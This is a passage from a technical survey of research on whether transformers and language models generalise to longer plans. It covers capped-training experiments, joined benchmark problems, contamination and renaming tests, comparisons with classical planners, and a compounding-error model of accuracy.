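3. Choose the training settings, and the moment to stop, by accuracy on new routes of 5 to 20 steps.
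4. Test on another set of routes of 5 to 20 steps, then on routes of 21 to 60.
5. Repeat everything with different random starting weights (seeds), and report every run.

The first move has two options and a lookahead of 4 at every route length, and the number of nodes stays the same. So if accuracy falls after 20 steps, the length of the route is the likely cause.

Step 3 matters because accuracy on long problems can rise and fall during training. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits alongside related tasks with up to 32 digits. Accuracy on additions of up to 16 digits rose quickly and stayed stable, but accuracy on additions of 17 to 32 digits fluctuated widely as training continued. Someone who stopped training when accuracy on the long additions was highest would be reporting a result that depended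 on lucky timing.

Results also depend on the random seed. Cai and colleagues ran each experiment with five seeds on the same data, and only some of the runs generalised. If a training recipe works in 30% of runs, five runs will all fail about 17% of the time, and three runs will all fail about 34% of the time. A few failed runs are therefore weak evidence that a network can't learn a task.

Many experiments that sound similar don't limit training to short plans. *Planning with Transformers* runs a small transformer in a loop and gives it only the current instruction in each round, which keeps the input about the same size however long the plan is. It reports success rates above 99% on blocksworld and on the pancake puzzle, where the solver sorts a stack by flipping the top part of it. But the training data included instances of every size in the test, so the result shows generalisation to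 new instances of familiar sizes. The design might well help with longer plans, but these two experiments don't test that.

### Holding out related tasks

Leaving long plans out of the training data is not enough if the data contain long examples of a similar task. Cai and colleagues trained transformers on a main task with short examples and a related task with longer ones:

| Main task | Cap | Related task | Cap |
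|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | 16 digits | Add without carrying, and mark where carries occur | 32 digits |
| Add two numbers | 16 digits | Subtract | 32 digits |
| Copy a string | 16 characters | Find what followed a given piece of text | 32 characters |
| Reverse a string and swap upper and lower case | 16 characters | Each operation separately | 32 characters |
| Trace a search through a maze | 32 nodes | Find the shortest path | 64 nodes |

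Models trained only on the main task failed on problems longer than those in their training data. Models trained on both tasks could often do the main task at lengths they had seen only in the related one. For addition, accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, the maximum length in the related tasks, so the models had not learned a method that works at any length.

Training on longer inputs was not enough by itself. The models did not generalise when the longer task had the same format as addition but only required copying the first number. The length caps on the two tasks also had to be fairly close. Cai and colleagues varied both from 4 to 256 digits and found the strongest transfer when the related task's cap was between half and twice that of the main task.

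The maze experiment is the closest to planning. Each maze has exactly one path between any two nodes. In one task, the model writes out the shortest path and must choose correctly at every branch. In the other, it writes a search trace, which may enter a dead end and back out. Long examples of either task helped with the other. However, Cai and colleagues measured length by the number of nodes in the maze, and two nodes in a 64-node maze may be only a few steps apart. A strict test of longer plans would also cap the length of the path.

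Pretraining on ordinary text can serve as the related task. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, taken between 160,000 and 2.56 million steps of pretraining. Later checkpoints generalised better to longer additions and larger mazes, even though the maze tokens were new to the model. When a pretrained model succeeds on long problems after fine-tuning on short ones, its pretraining may therefore be part of the reason.

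### Making names and positions familiar

Test problems should differ from training problems only in length, so everything else in them has to appear in training. If training graphs use node names 1 to 32 and test graphs use 1 to 64, the model has learned nothing about half the names. Cai and colleagues avoided this by drawing every maze on the same 8 × 8 grid and varying how much of it the maze filled.

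Token positions cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. A transformer usually uses a position encoding to represent the order of its input. With a learned absolute encoding, it learns a separate set of numbers for each position. If no training input exceeds 100 tokens, the numbers for position 150 remain untrained, and the model may fail there even if it has learned to plan.

Sarrof and colleagues describe a remedy called the offset trick. To prepare a model for 200 positions, the researcher shifts each training input of up to 100 tokens by a random 0 to 100 positions. The model learns to use all 200 positions without seeing an input longer than 100 tokens. The trick also works for numbered objects.

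The best position encoding seems to depend on the experiment. In earlier work, Kazemnejad and colleagues favoured using no position encoding for length generalisation. Cai and colleagues found that transfer between tasks was mostly weaker without rotary encoding, a common method that represents how far apart two tokens are. Trying more than one encoding is worthwhile before concluding that a type of network can't generalise.

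### What a transformer can compute and what it learns

A model can generalise to any length only if some setting of its weights solves the task at every length and training finds such a setting. Training can fail to find one even when it exists. Zhang and colleagues' BERT, for example, could solve SimpleLogic with weights set by hand, but training did not find a general solution.

Núñez-Molina and colleagues proved that certain transformers can check plans written in STRIPS, the standard planning language, when the set of objects is fixed. But the transformers that Sarrof and colleagues trained on a STRIPS domain became less accurate as plans got longer.

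Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to predict which tasks transformers will learn to solve at any length, using RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Their RASP-L conjecture is that transformers generalise in length only on tasks that a RASP-L program can solve. Huang and colleagues later made the idea precise with a related language, C-RASP, which works mainly by counting. A C-RASP program can compare additions with removals, as in the earlier example of the coloured balls, but it can't, in general, find the most recent action that mattered or determine whether an action has occurred an odd or even number of times.

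Sarrof and colleagues extend C-RASP to problems in which the number of objects also grows. They model training as an idealised procedure that selects the simplest transformer among those that are correct on every input up to half the target length, with a penalty for depth and for reliance on distant positions. They prove that if their extended language can express the task, the selected transformer is also correct on inputs of the full target length, once that length is large enough.

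This guarantee is limited in practice because real training doesn't examine every short input or reliably find the simplest solution. The theorem also gives no minimum length for the training examples, so a model that fails with a cap of 20 might succeed with a cap of 100.

### Which planning domains allow it

Whether the theory predicts success depends on what actions do to the facts:

| Kind of domain | What actions can do | What checking a plan requires | Result on longer plans |
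|---|---|---|---|
| Delete-free | Only make facts true | See whether a fact was true at the start or became true later | Mostly accurate, with a mild decline |
| Well-formed | Every effect changes something | Count additions and removals | Accurate |
| Unrestricted STRIPS | Some effects may change nothing | Sometimes find the last action that affected a fact | Accuracy fell |
| Conditional effects | The same action may have different effects in different states | Sometimes tell odd from even | Chance level |

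For the last column, Sarrof and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200, using four seeds. In the delete-free domain, a robot carried balls between rooms. The unrestricted domain was the bag of coloured balls. They also built well-formed versions of both.

In two of the domains, longer plans came with more objects, so Sarrof and colleagues tested the two factors separately. They first kept plans at 100 actions while adding objects, then kept the number of objects fixed while lengthening the plans. Performance on the well-formed versions held up in both tests. Performance on the unrestricted ball domain fell in both, so plan length was not the only problem.

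The clearest comparison comes from Lights Out, a puzzle on a 5 × 5 grid in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. In the version with conditional effects, "press the corner light" is a single action whose result depends on which lights are already on. The trained models did no better than guessing on this version, where checking the final state requires working out whether each light has switched an odd or even number of times.

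The well-formed version is the same puzzle, but has a separate action for each combination of states of the lights that a press changes, such as "press the corner light when it is on and both neighbours are off". This increases the number of actions from 25 to 512, but the models checked longer plans perfectly. Each action now records those states, so the model can compare counts.

Sarrof and colleagues report that 70% of the domains in the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition come with generators that produce only well-formed problems. A benchmark built from the track's generators could easily be skewed, because it would mostly contain domains where theory predicts success.

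### Single skills and sequences of skills

Training on whole plans is expensive, so it is tempting to teach a model each step separately and hope that it can put them together. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this with exercises on data structures, the arrangements that programs use to store information. One of their examples starts with the list [1, 2, 3], counting positions from 0:

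```
insert 4 at position 2  →  [1, 2, 4, 3]
delete position 0       →  [2, 4, 3]
insert 5 at position 1  →  [2, 5, 4, 3]
```

An atomic task asks for the result of one such operation. A compound task asks for the final list after several. He and colleagues divide compound tasks into three levels:

- A single-skill chain repeats one operation, such as insertion.
- A multi-skill chain mixes operations, here insertion and deletion.
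- A branch-merge graph splits the work into parts and later combines their results. The test case is a segment tree, which halves a list until only single numbers remain, then builds up summaries such as the sum of each part.

The chains used five data structures, including lists and search trees. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open language model. He and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and receives a reward for each correct final answer. One version practised only atomic tasks and another only compound tasks. Both trained on lengths 5 to 10, and the tests went up to 30. The results are averages over three runs:

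| Level | Effect of atomic training on compound tasks | Effect of compound training on compound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single-skill chain | Slight improvement | Clear improvement |
| Multi-skill chain | Little or none | Clear improvement |
| Branch-merge graph | Little, with accuracy soon near zero | Large improvement, but a steep fall with length |

Compound training mostly preserved or improved accuracy on atomic tasks as well. He et al. found the same pattern on multi-skill chains with two other models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

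Their explanation is partly that errors accumulate over a long task and partly that atomic training may miss situations that arise in the middle of one. They give the extreme example of a hypothetical model that has to insert the numbers 1 to 30 into a list, one after another, and can do every insertion except the last. It scores 97% when tested on the 30 insertions separately but fails every time it has to do them all in sequence. In branch-merge tasks, the model may also have to choose among several steps that are ready at once, which never happens in an atomic task.

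Extra practice is probably not the main reason for the difference between the two versions. The compound version did get several times as much practice, because both versions trained for 30 rounds of 128 problems and each compound problem contained 5 to 10 operations. But on multi-skill chains, the two versions were about equally good at single operations after training, and on the branch-merge task all the models were already close to perfect at single operations.

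### What "length" means in these results

The length curves are harder to interpret than the comparison between training methods, because longer compound tasks in the chains have both more operations and a larger starting data structure. A task of length 30 has 30 operations, for example, and starts from a larger structure than a task of length 10. In atomic tasks, only the size of the structure grows. Accuracy fell much less on those, so the number of operations probably causes most of the decline on compound tasks.

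Longer multi-skill chains also contain more switches between skills. Each operation is an insertion with probability 0.7 and a deletion with probability 0.3, so the expected number of switches is 0.42 per pair of neighbouring operations, or about 4 at length 10 and 12 at length 30. He and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of switches and found that more switches made the task harder. To separate the effect of switching from that of length, a generator could keep the same 30 operations and vary only their order.

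He and colleagues conclude that combining branches is a bigger obstacle than long chains or switching skills. The comparison is not quite fair. Counting the operations in their description, a segment tree over n numbers takes 5n − 3 of them:

```
n      starting summaries for single numbers
n − 1  splits
n − 1  merges
2n − 1 assembled nodes
```

If length means the size of the starting list, a tree of length 30 needs 147 operations, compared with 30 in a chain. The tree's answer is also much longer, with 59 nodes of six numbers each. This extra work may explain some of the collapse on branch-merge tasks. A fairer test would compare chains and trees with the same number of operations and answers of similar size.

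### Supervised and reinforcement learning

He and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. They produced these solutions by writing a template for each operation and filling in the values with a program. On multi-skill chains, the supervised model did well at the trained lengths but much worse on longer ones. The reinforcement-learning model generalised better.

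The results suggest that the supervised model mainly learned the pattern of its training examples. The fixed template may also have hurt generalisation. In preliminary experiments with reinforcement learning, requiring the model to state intermediate results in a set format lowered its accuracy, perhaps by interfering with self-correction. Training on worked solutions that included checking and correcting mistakes might have helped the model generalise better.

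Compound training also helped on problems structured differently from those in training. The trained model beat the original on search trees that were either more or less balanced, and on graphs that were either denser or sparser. It improved only modestly on tasks that needed a new skill, such as splitting points by their position in two dimensions.

### The tool-calling pilot

The last experiment used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model turns a request into calls to software functions. One version of the model trained on 300 requests that needed a single call, and another on 300 that needed several. As before, training on single calls did not generalise well to multiple calls, while training on multiple calls worked for both.

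This supports the finding about training data but does not test longer plans. The multi-call requests, such as asking for the weather in several cities, are from the benchmark's "parallel" category. The calls don't depend on one another, and the test did not vary how many were needed. A pilot on length generalisation would need tasks in which each call uses the previous call's result, with more calls per task in testing than in training.

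The data-structure tasks have a different limitation. The prompt lists every operation in order, so the model has to carry out a plan and keep track of the state, which planning also requires, but it never has to search for the right actions. The example above would become a planning problem if the prompt gave the model [1, 2, 3] and asked for three operations that produce [2, 5, 4, 3]. A program could check any answer by running the operations.

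### Joining short problems into longer ones

Another way to make long tasks is to chain existing short ones. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) did this with GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In one chain, the answer to the first problem is the $10 a babysitter earns. In the second, a wallet costs ten times that amount, and the answer is the $5 more a girl needs to buy it. That 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter in the last problem, where a man writes to each of two friends twice a week, and the answer is the 1,040 pages he writes in a year.

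They trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct by reinforcement learning, starting with single problems and moving on to chains of two, three, four and five. Because they tested the model after each stage, the results amount to a series of capped experiments. The scores in bold are for chains longer than any in training:

| Longest chain in training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
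| Original model | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 83.2% | **39.4%** | **18.4%** | **3.0%** | **2.1%** | **0.3%** | **0.0%** |
| 2 | 85.9% | 56.2% | **28.6%** | **12.1%** | **6.3%** | **1.3%** | **0.5%** |
| 3 | 84.9% | 56.2% | 37.8% | **15.6%** | **8.6%** | **3.3%** | **0.3%** |
| 4 | 85.5% | 57.1% | 40.1% | 18.2% | **9.2%** | **3.5%** | **1.7%** |
| 5 | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% | **3.5%** | **2.2%** |

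Training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 20.1% to 28.6%, and training on chains of up to three raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%. This is length generalisation, but only over a short range. The final model solved 2.2% of chains of eight. The spacing of the scores suggests there were about 400 of these chains, so the model solved roughly nine.

Training on single problems alone, with the same amount of computation, brought accuracy on pairs to only 37.1%, so the extra training in later stages doesn't explain the gains.

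The order of training made a large difference. Motwani and colleagues also trained a model on a mix of chains of one to five problems, using the same amount of computation. It scored 12.7% on pairs and 2.0% on chains of three, worse than the original model.

*R-HORIZON* (2025) joins harder problems by rewriting a number in one problem in terms of the previous problem's answer. For example, if the first answer is 809 and the next problem contains the number 4, the prompt replaces the 4 with "the previous answer minus 805". A model that solves the first problem correctly recovers the original second problem, so the difficulty of the individual problems doesn't change, whereas in *H1* a new number can make a problem easier or harder.

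Restoring the original problem has a disadvantage, because a model may have been trained on it. In one example chain, the fourth problem concerns a 13th root of unity other than a number that the model must work out from the third answer. Anyone who has seen such problems could guess that this number is 1, and the calculation of the fourth answer doesn't use it. The researchers found many chains in which a model got the final answer right after an earlier mistake, and they suspect that the problems were in its training data. They therefore count a chain as correct only if every answer is right.

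Scores fell steeply with this rule. DeepSeek's R1 went from 87.3% on single problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, to 24.6% on chains of five. The researchers then trained a smaller model, R1-Qwen-7B, on chains of different lengths and tested it on chains of eight problems from MATH500, another mathematics benchmark:

| Training | Single problems | Chains of 8 |
|---|---|---|
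| None beyond the original model | 93.6% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 8.4% |
| Chains of 2 | 95.4% | 21.4% |
| Chains of 4 | 94.6% | 50.6% |

Training on chains of four problems improved performance on chains of eight by much more than in *H1*. But the training sets differed in difficulty as well as length. The researchers kept only chains that the model would solve more than 25% of the time if errors were independent, so the typical problem needed a success rate above 50% in a pair and above 71% in a chain of four. Because the longer chains contained easier problems, the table can't show how much of the gain came from length.

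### Planning or carrying a result forward

Neither way of joining problems requires a longer plan, because the prompt lists the problems in order and includes how each answer is used in the next. A model may have to plan its solution to each problem, but between problems it only has to carry a number forward.

*R-HORIZON* includes a comparison without the links, in which the model solves several unrelated problems in one response. R1-Qwen-7B still did worse than its success rates on single problems would predict, and adding the links lowered accuracy further. Most of the increase in errors came from mistakes within the problems, while errors in calculating the links remained fairly rare. Models also often stopped before answering every problem. These results show weaknesses in long tasks, but they don't measure how far ahead a model can plan.

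Training on joined problems may still improve planning indirectly. After training on GSM8K chains, Motwani and colleagues' model scored 10.5% on the 2024 AIME, up from 5.1%. AIME problems require the solver to choose an approach, but the gain is between one and two more correct answers out of 30. The model's score on propositional logic puzzles rose more convincingly, from 22.9% to 47.1%, while its geometry score fell slightly.

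A joined benchmark tests planning only if its designer lets the model choose which problems to solve. For example, the prompt could offer twenty problems, each of which unlocks two others, and allow the model to solve only six. If just one sequence leads to the final problem, the model has to look ahead before choosing the first one. The designer could then lengthen the sequence while keeping the problems equally difficult.

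## Testing models whose training data are unknown

With most commercial models, outsiders don't know which plan lengths, domains or generators the training data included. Solving fifty-step problems doesn't establish length generalisation in such a model, because fifty steps may be a typical length in its training data. Publishing a model's weights doesn't help unless the developer also publishes the data.

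Without the data, an evaluator can still find out:

- how often the model succeeds at a given length
- whether it still succeeds when the names in a problem change
- how it compares with a solver on the same tasks
- how it changes after fine-tuning on data the evaluator has chosen

### Contamination and familiarity

Contamination means that the training data contained the test problems or their answers. Researchers usually avoid it by generating new problems, because a model can't have memorised an answer that didn't exist when its training ended. But the model may still have been trained on many problems of the same kind. Training on thousands of blocksworld problems, for example, could teach it a method that works only in blocksworld.

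In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, on 40,000 problems from ten domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition (IPC). The model's plans were valid for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from those domains, but it produced no valid plans for 500 problems from two other domains. An evaluator who had seen only the first result might have mistaken it for a capable general planner. A larger model would probably transfer better, but testing it on new problems from the domains it was trained on can't show whether it does.

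### Early failures in blocksworld

For several years, the best-known findings on language models and planning were negative. Many came from PlanBench, a benchmark that Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) summarise this work in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. Models wrote plausible plans that often failed when a program checked them, especially if the researchers had disguised the names of actions and objects. Later reasoning models did much better but remained unreliable on larger and disguised problems.

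These findings no longer describe the strongest models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025; since updated with newer models) tested models on blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. PlanBench's tasks have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 larger tasks.

Models may still be poor at recognising that a task has no solution. OpenAI's o1-preview spotted only 27% of unsolvable blocksworld problems, and the four models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested spotted unsolvable tasks in under 10% of attempts. One of the four was the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so newer models may do better.

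### 360 new tasks and three planners

Corrêa and colleagues took eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition (IPC) and generated 45 new tasks in each, using the competition's ranges of task sizes. The models received each task in the standard planning language, along with two worked examples from other domains. They had one attempt at each task and no tools. Any valid plan counted, however long, and the validation program VAL checked every action.

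The researchers gave the same tasks to three classical planners, which are programs that search for a plan systematically. LAMA is a common baseline, while DecStar and Scorpion Maidu won two tracks of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. These are the numbers of tasks solved, out of 360:

| System | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
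| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The rise in scores from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 is far too large to be chance. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains it. Newer models may also have been trained on more planning problems, and the scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

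Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is less secure, because it depends on the mix of domains:

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro, original names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stack blocks) | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Floortile (paint a floor with robots) | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 36 | 35 | 45 |
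| Rovers (explore a planet) | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Sokoban (push boxes) | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Spanner (collect spanners and tighten nuts) | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 30 | 34 | 33 |

With the original names, each system wins four domains. Without Childsnack, the planner would lead by 211 to 201.

An evaluator who compares a model with a solver should also report the solver's time and memory limits, since Scorpion Maidu, for example, might solve more tasks with higher limits. Computing resources matter too, since the planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips.

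### Changing the names

To test whether models depend on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every action, predicate and object name with a random string (the random-names column), which changes only the labels in the valid plans. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks with random names, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. Some of the smaller changes are probably noise, since Gemini 3 Pro solved four more blocksworld tasks with random names than with the original ones.

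Renaming doesn't hide the structure of a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite the random names, but never the other four domains. It lost seven tasks in the recognised group and seven in the unrecognised group, so recognising a domain gave it no obvious advantage. It could still have used familiar patterns without naming them.

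Changing the names gradually shows how performance depends on them. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, used 40 small blocksworld tasks and replaced a growing share of the predicate and action names with meaningless ones. The success rate of Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, changed as follows:

| Names replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
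|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plans | 67.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 40.0% |

The set of tasks is small, so only the overall fall is convincing. Because each task keeps its shortest plan, the fall can't come from longer or structurally harder problems.

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, found that deliberately misleading names can lower scores much further than random strings do. Some cybersecurity evaluators similarly rewrite capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model searches for a hidden string, to make them less familiar.

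To test whether the effect of renaming changes with plan length, an evaluator can run every task at each length with both the original names and meaningless ones. If renaming lowers the success rate by 5 points on ten-step plans and 40 points on fifty-step plans, the model's success on long plans depends heavily on meaningful names.

### Long plans that need little search

The strongest models in Corrêa and colleagues' tests produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one of 1,729 steps in Miconic, where a lift carries passengers between floors. The lift can serve passengers one at a time, with four actions for each: go to the passenger, pick them up, go to their destination and let them out. This method requires no looking ahead, and it gives a plan of up to 1,880 steps for 470 passengers, the largest number in the benchmark.

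Gemini 3.1 Pro often used a similarly general method in blocksworld, putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. This method works for any number of blocks, so these long plans do not contradict reasoning models' failures on DeepRD at much shorter lookaheads. Corrêa and colleagues also note that the models did particularly well in domains with repetitive action patterns.

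The paper gives the lengths of the plans that models found, but not the share of tasks they solved at each length. To calculate that share, the evaluator needs a length for every task, including those the model failed, and so must assign lengths without relying on the model's answers. A planner's solutions would provide lengths only for the tasks it solved. In Spanner, LAMA solved just 15 of the 45 tasks, so its longest plan has only 21 steps, and some of the unsolved tasks probably need much longer plans.

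One solution is to build tasks whose shortest plan is known in advance. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of planning with software tools, groups its tasks by the length of the shortest valid solution. Accuracy generally fell as that length grew.

### Varying length and difficulty separately

*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with separate settings for length and difficulty. In one of its six domains, the model receives a course timetable with five days of seven periods each. Some slots are hidden, and the model has to fill the hidden ones from a list of 25 courses.

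A slot in the timetable may have its own rules, such as a maximum price of 460 for its course. The whole timetable also has rules, such as a minimum of 85 credits and a maximum total price of 10,895. Most wrong courses break a rule of their own slot, so a model can reject them one at a time. Decoys are wrong courses that meet their slot's rules but make it impossible to meet the rules for the whole timetable.

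The number of hidden slots, from 1 to 21, controls length, and the total number of decoys, from 0 to 25, controls difficulty. Yang and colleagues tested 13 models on 324 tasks, with these results among others:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 84.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 46.9% |

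The researchers checked two settings, the number of hidden slots and the number of decoys, on the 4B, 9B and 27B models. With no decoys, the number of interaction steps rose roughly in line with the number of hidden slots. With 15 hidden slots, all three models scored lower as decoys increased. Across the full set of tasks, the stronger models did worse as either setting rose, while the weakest scored near zero almost everywhere.

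Without decoys, the model can fill each slot separately, so a task with 21 slots is closer to 21 short tasks than to one long plan. With decoys, the slots depend on one another, but a fixed decoy budget leaves fewer decoys per slot as the number of slots increases. A budget of 15 provides 15 decoys for a single slot, but an average of one per slot for 15 slots. Scores at a fixed budget may therefore understate the effect of length. Keeping the average number of decoys per slot constant would make tasks of different lengths easier to compare.

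Each combination of settings has only six tasks, one per domain. The average over all decoy budgets at a given number of slots is more reliable because it covers 54 tasks.

The benchmark's code is public, so evaluators can generate new tasks, but developers can also use it to generate training data. The best protection is to test models whose training ended before the code was released, though their training data may include similar scheduling problems.

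### Models released since mid-2026

In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) tested several recent models on a four-by-four sliding puzzle. The solver slides numbered tiles into the one empty cell until the tiles are in order. Some boards have up to three blocked cells. The models had to give all the moves in one response, without tools.

Cheng and Ling fixed the solution length by working backwards from the solved board, using only moves that took a tile one step further from its place. After 40 such moves, the tiles are a total of 40 steps from their places. Each move can bring only one tile one step closer, so no solution can be shorter than 40 moves.

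At least 89% of every model's plans contained only legal moves. The table gives the percentage of these legal plans that reached the goal:

| Model | 10 moves | 40 moves | 50 or 60 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5 | 79.5 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2 | 76.6 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.2 | 41.7 | 11.2 |
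| Claude Haiku 4.5 (an older model) | 80.4 | 31.9 | 12.6 |

The boards in the last column all have two or three blocked cells, so length may not explain the whole change from 40 moves.

The three models that solved every board took more moves than necessary, although the prompt asked for a shortest plan. The shortest plan was on average 82% as long as Astra's on 30-move boards and 63% as long on 40-move boards. On the longest boards, Astra used about 71 extra moves.

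Cheng and Ling acknowledge that their generator produces only boards with a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place. A greedy rule might therefore solve some of them. But a plan made only of such moves would be a shortest plan, and 26.7% of Astra's plans on boards of 10 to 40 moves were that short, so a purely greedy rule can't explain the rest.

Familiarity with the sliding puzzle might explain Astra's perfect score at 60 moves. The puzzle is very well known, and standard methods, such as placing the tiles row by row, solve ordinary boards, though with extra moves. The blocked cells make simple recall less likely, since a standard method would have to be adapted to them, but the score still doesn't show that Astra can plan 60 moves ahead.

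Astra does much worse on some less familiar tasks. It averaged 49.80% on the planning tasks in *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark about knots, enclosures and other topological relations. These tasks may be harder than sliding puzzles, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of familiarity.

### Fine-tuning on known data

Fine-tuning lets an evaluator control at least the last part of a model's training. Belcamino and colleagues used it to test three possible fixes for their model's failure on new domains: replacing names with arbitrary symbols, writing plans in a more compact form, and rewarding the model when VAL accepted its plan. None led to a valid plan in the two unseen domains. They ran each version once, on one small model, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

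The same approach can test length generalisation. Suppose a model solves 10% of 40-step problems before fine-tuning and 45% after fine-tuning on plans of 5 to 20 steps. The fine-tuning data contained no 40-step plans, so training on short plans improved performance on longer ones. But pretraining may have contributed, as in Cai and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment.

Some of the gain could also come from learning the answer format. To check, the evaluator can fine-tune a second copy of the model to reproduce supplied plans of 5 to 20 steps in the same format. If that copy reaches 30% on 40-step problems, the format may account for 20 of the 35 percentage points gained.

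This test is also possible on some commercial models whose weights are not released, because their developers offer fine-tuning. *The Depth Ceiling*, for example, used a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o.

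## Interpreting a fall in accuracy as plans grow

Longer plans give a model more chances to make small mistakes, so before attributing a fall in accuracy to poor planning, an evaluator should work out how large a fall those mistakes alone would cause.

### The compounding formula

Let s be the per-step success rate, the probability that the model gets a step right given that all earlier steps were right. If s is the same at every step and the model never repairs a mistake, a plan of n steps succeeds with this probability:

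```
P(n) = s × s × … × s = sⁿ
```

Setting P(n) to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the 50% length, at which the model succeeds half the time:

```
50% length = ln 0.5 / ln s
```

| Per-step success rate | 50% length | 80% length | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 22 steps | 37% |
| 0.995 | 138 steps | 45 steps | 61% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 223 steps | 90% |

When s is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the 50% length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and point out that a gain too small to notice on a short benchmark can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model completes.

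An evaluator can compare a real curve with the formula by taking the nth root of each accuracy, where n is the number of steps, to get a per-step rate. If a model solves 90% of ten-step problems, its per-step rate is 0.9895, which predicts 59% accuracy at fifty steps. A score near 59% would give no sign that the steps of longer plans are harder. A score of 20% would mean that the average rate had dropped to 0.968, and the evaluator would have to look for a cause.

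### When the formula fails

Steps may differ in difficulty. On a star graph with two equal arms, a model that guesses the first move and then copies each later edge with success rate s solves 0.5 × sⁿ⁻¹ of the problems that need n steps. If s is close to 1, its accuracy on short paths is near 50%, whereas it would be near 100% if every step, including the first, succeeded at rate s.

Problems may also differ in their per-step success rate. If the rate is 99.9% on half the problems and 95% on the other half, overall accuracy is 79% at ten steps and 46% at a hundred. The implied per-step rate rises from 97.7% to 99.2% because the easier problems supply nearly all the successes at a hundred steps, even though the model's rate on each kind of problem is unchanged.

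Accuracy falls more slowly as plans grow if the model can recover from errors. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs 80% of its mistakes, only 0.2% of steps do lasting damage, and the plan length at which accuracy falls to 50% grows from 69 steps to 346. Recovery is impossible after an irreversible action, and a scorer that stops at the first illegal move gives no credit for later repairs.

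These effects are hard to distinguish using a single curve. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord applied the constant-rate model to METR's tasks, measuring length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. Under this model, the 80% length should be about a third of the 50% length. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a larger gap, with the 80% length between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% length. Ord later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, as Ord had noted in the original paper.

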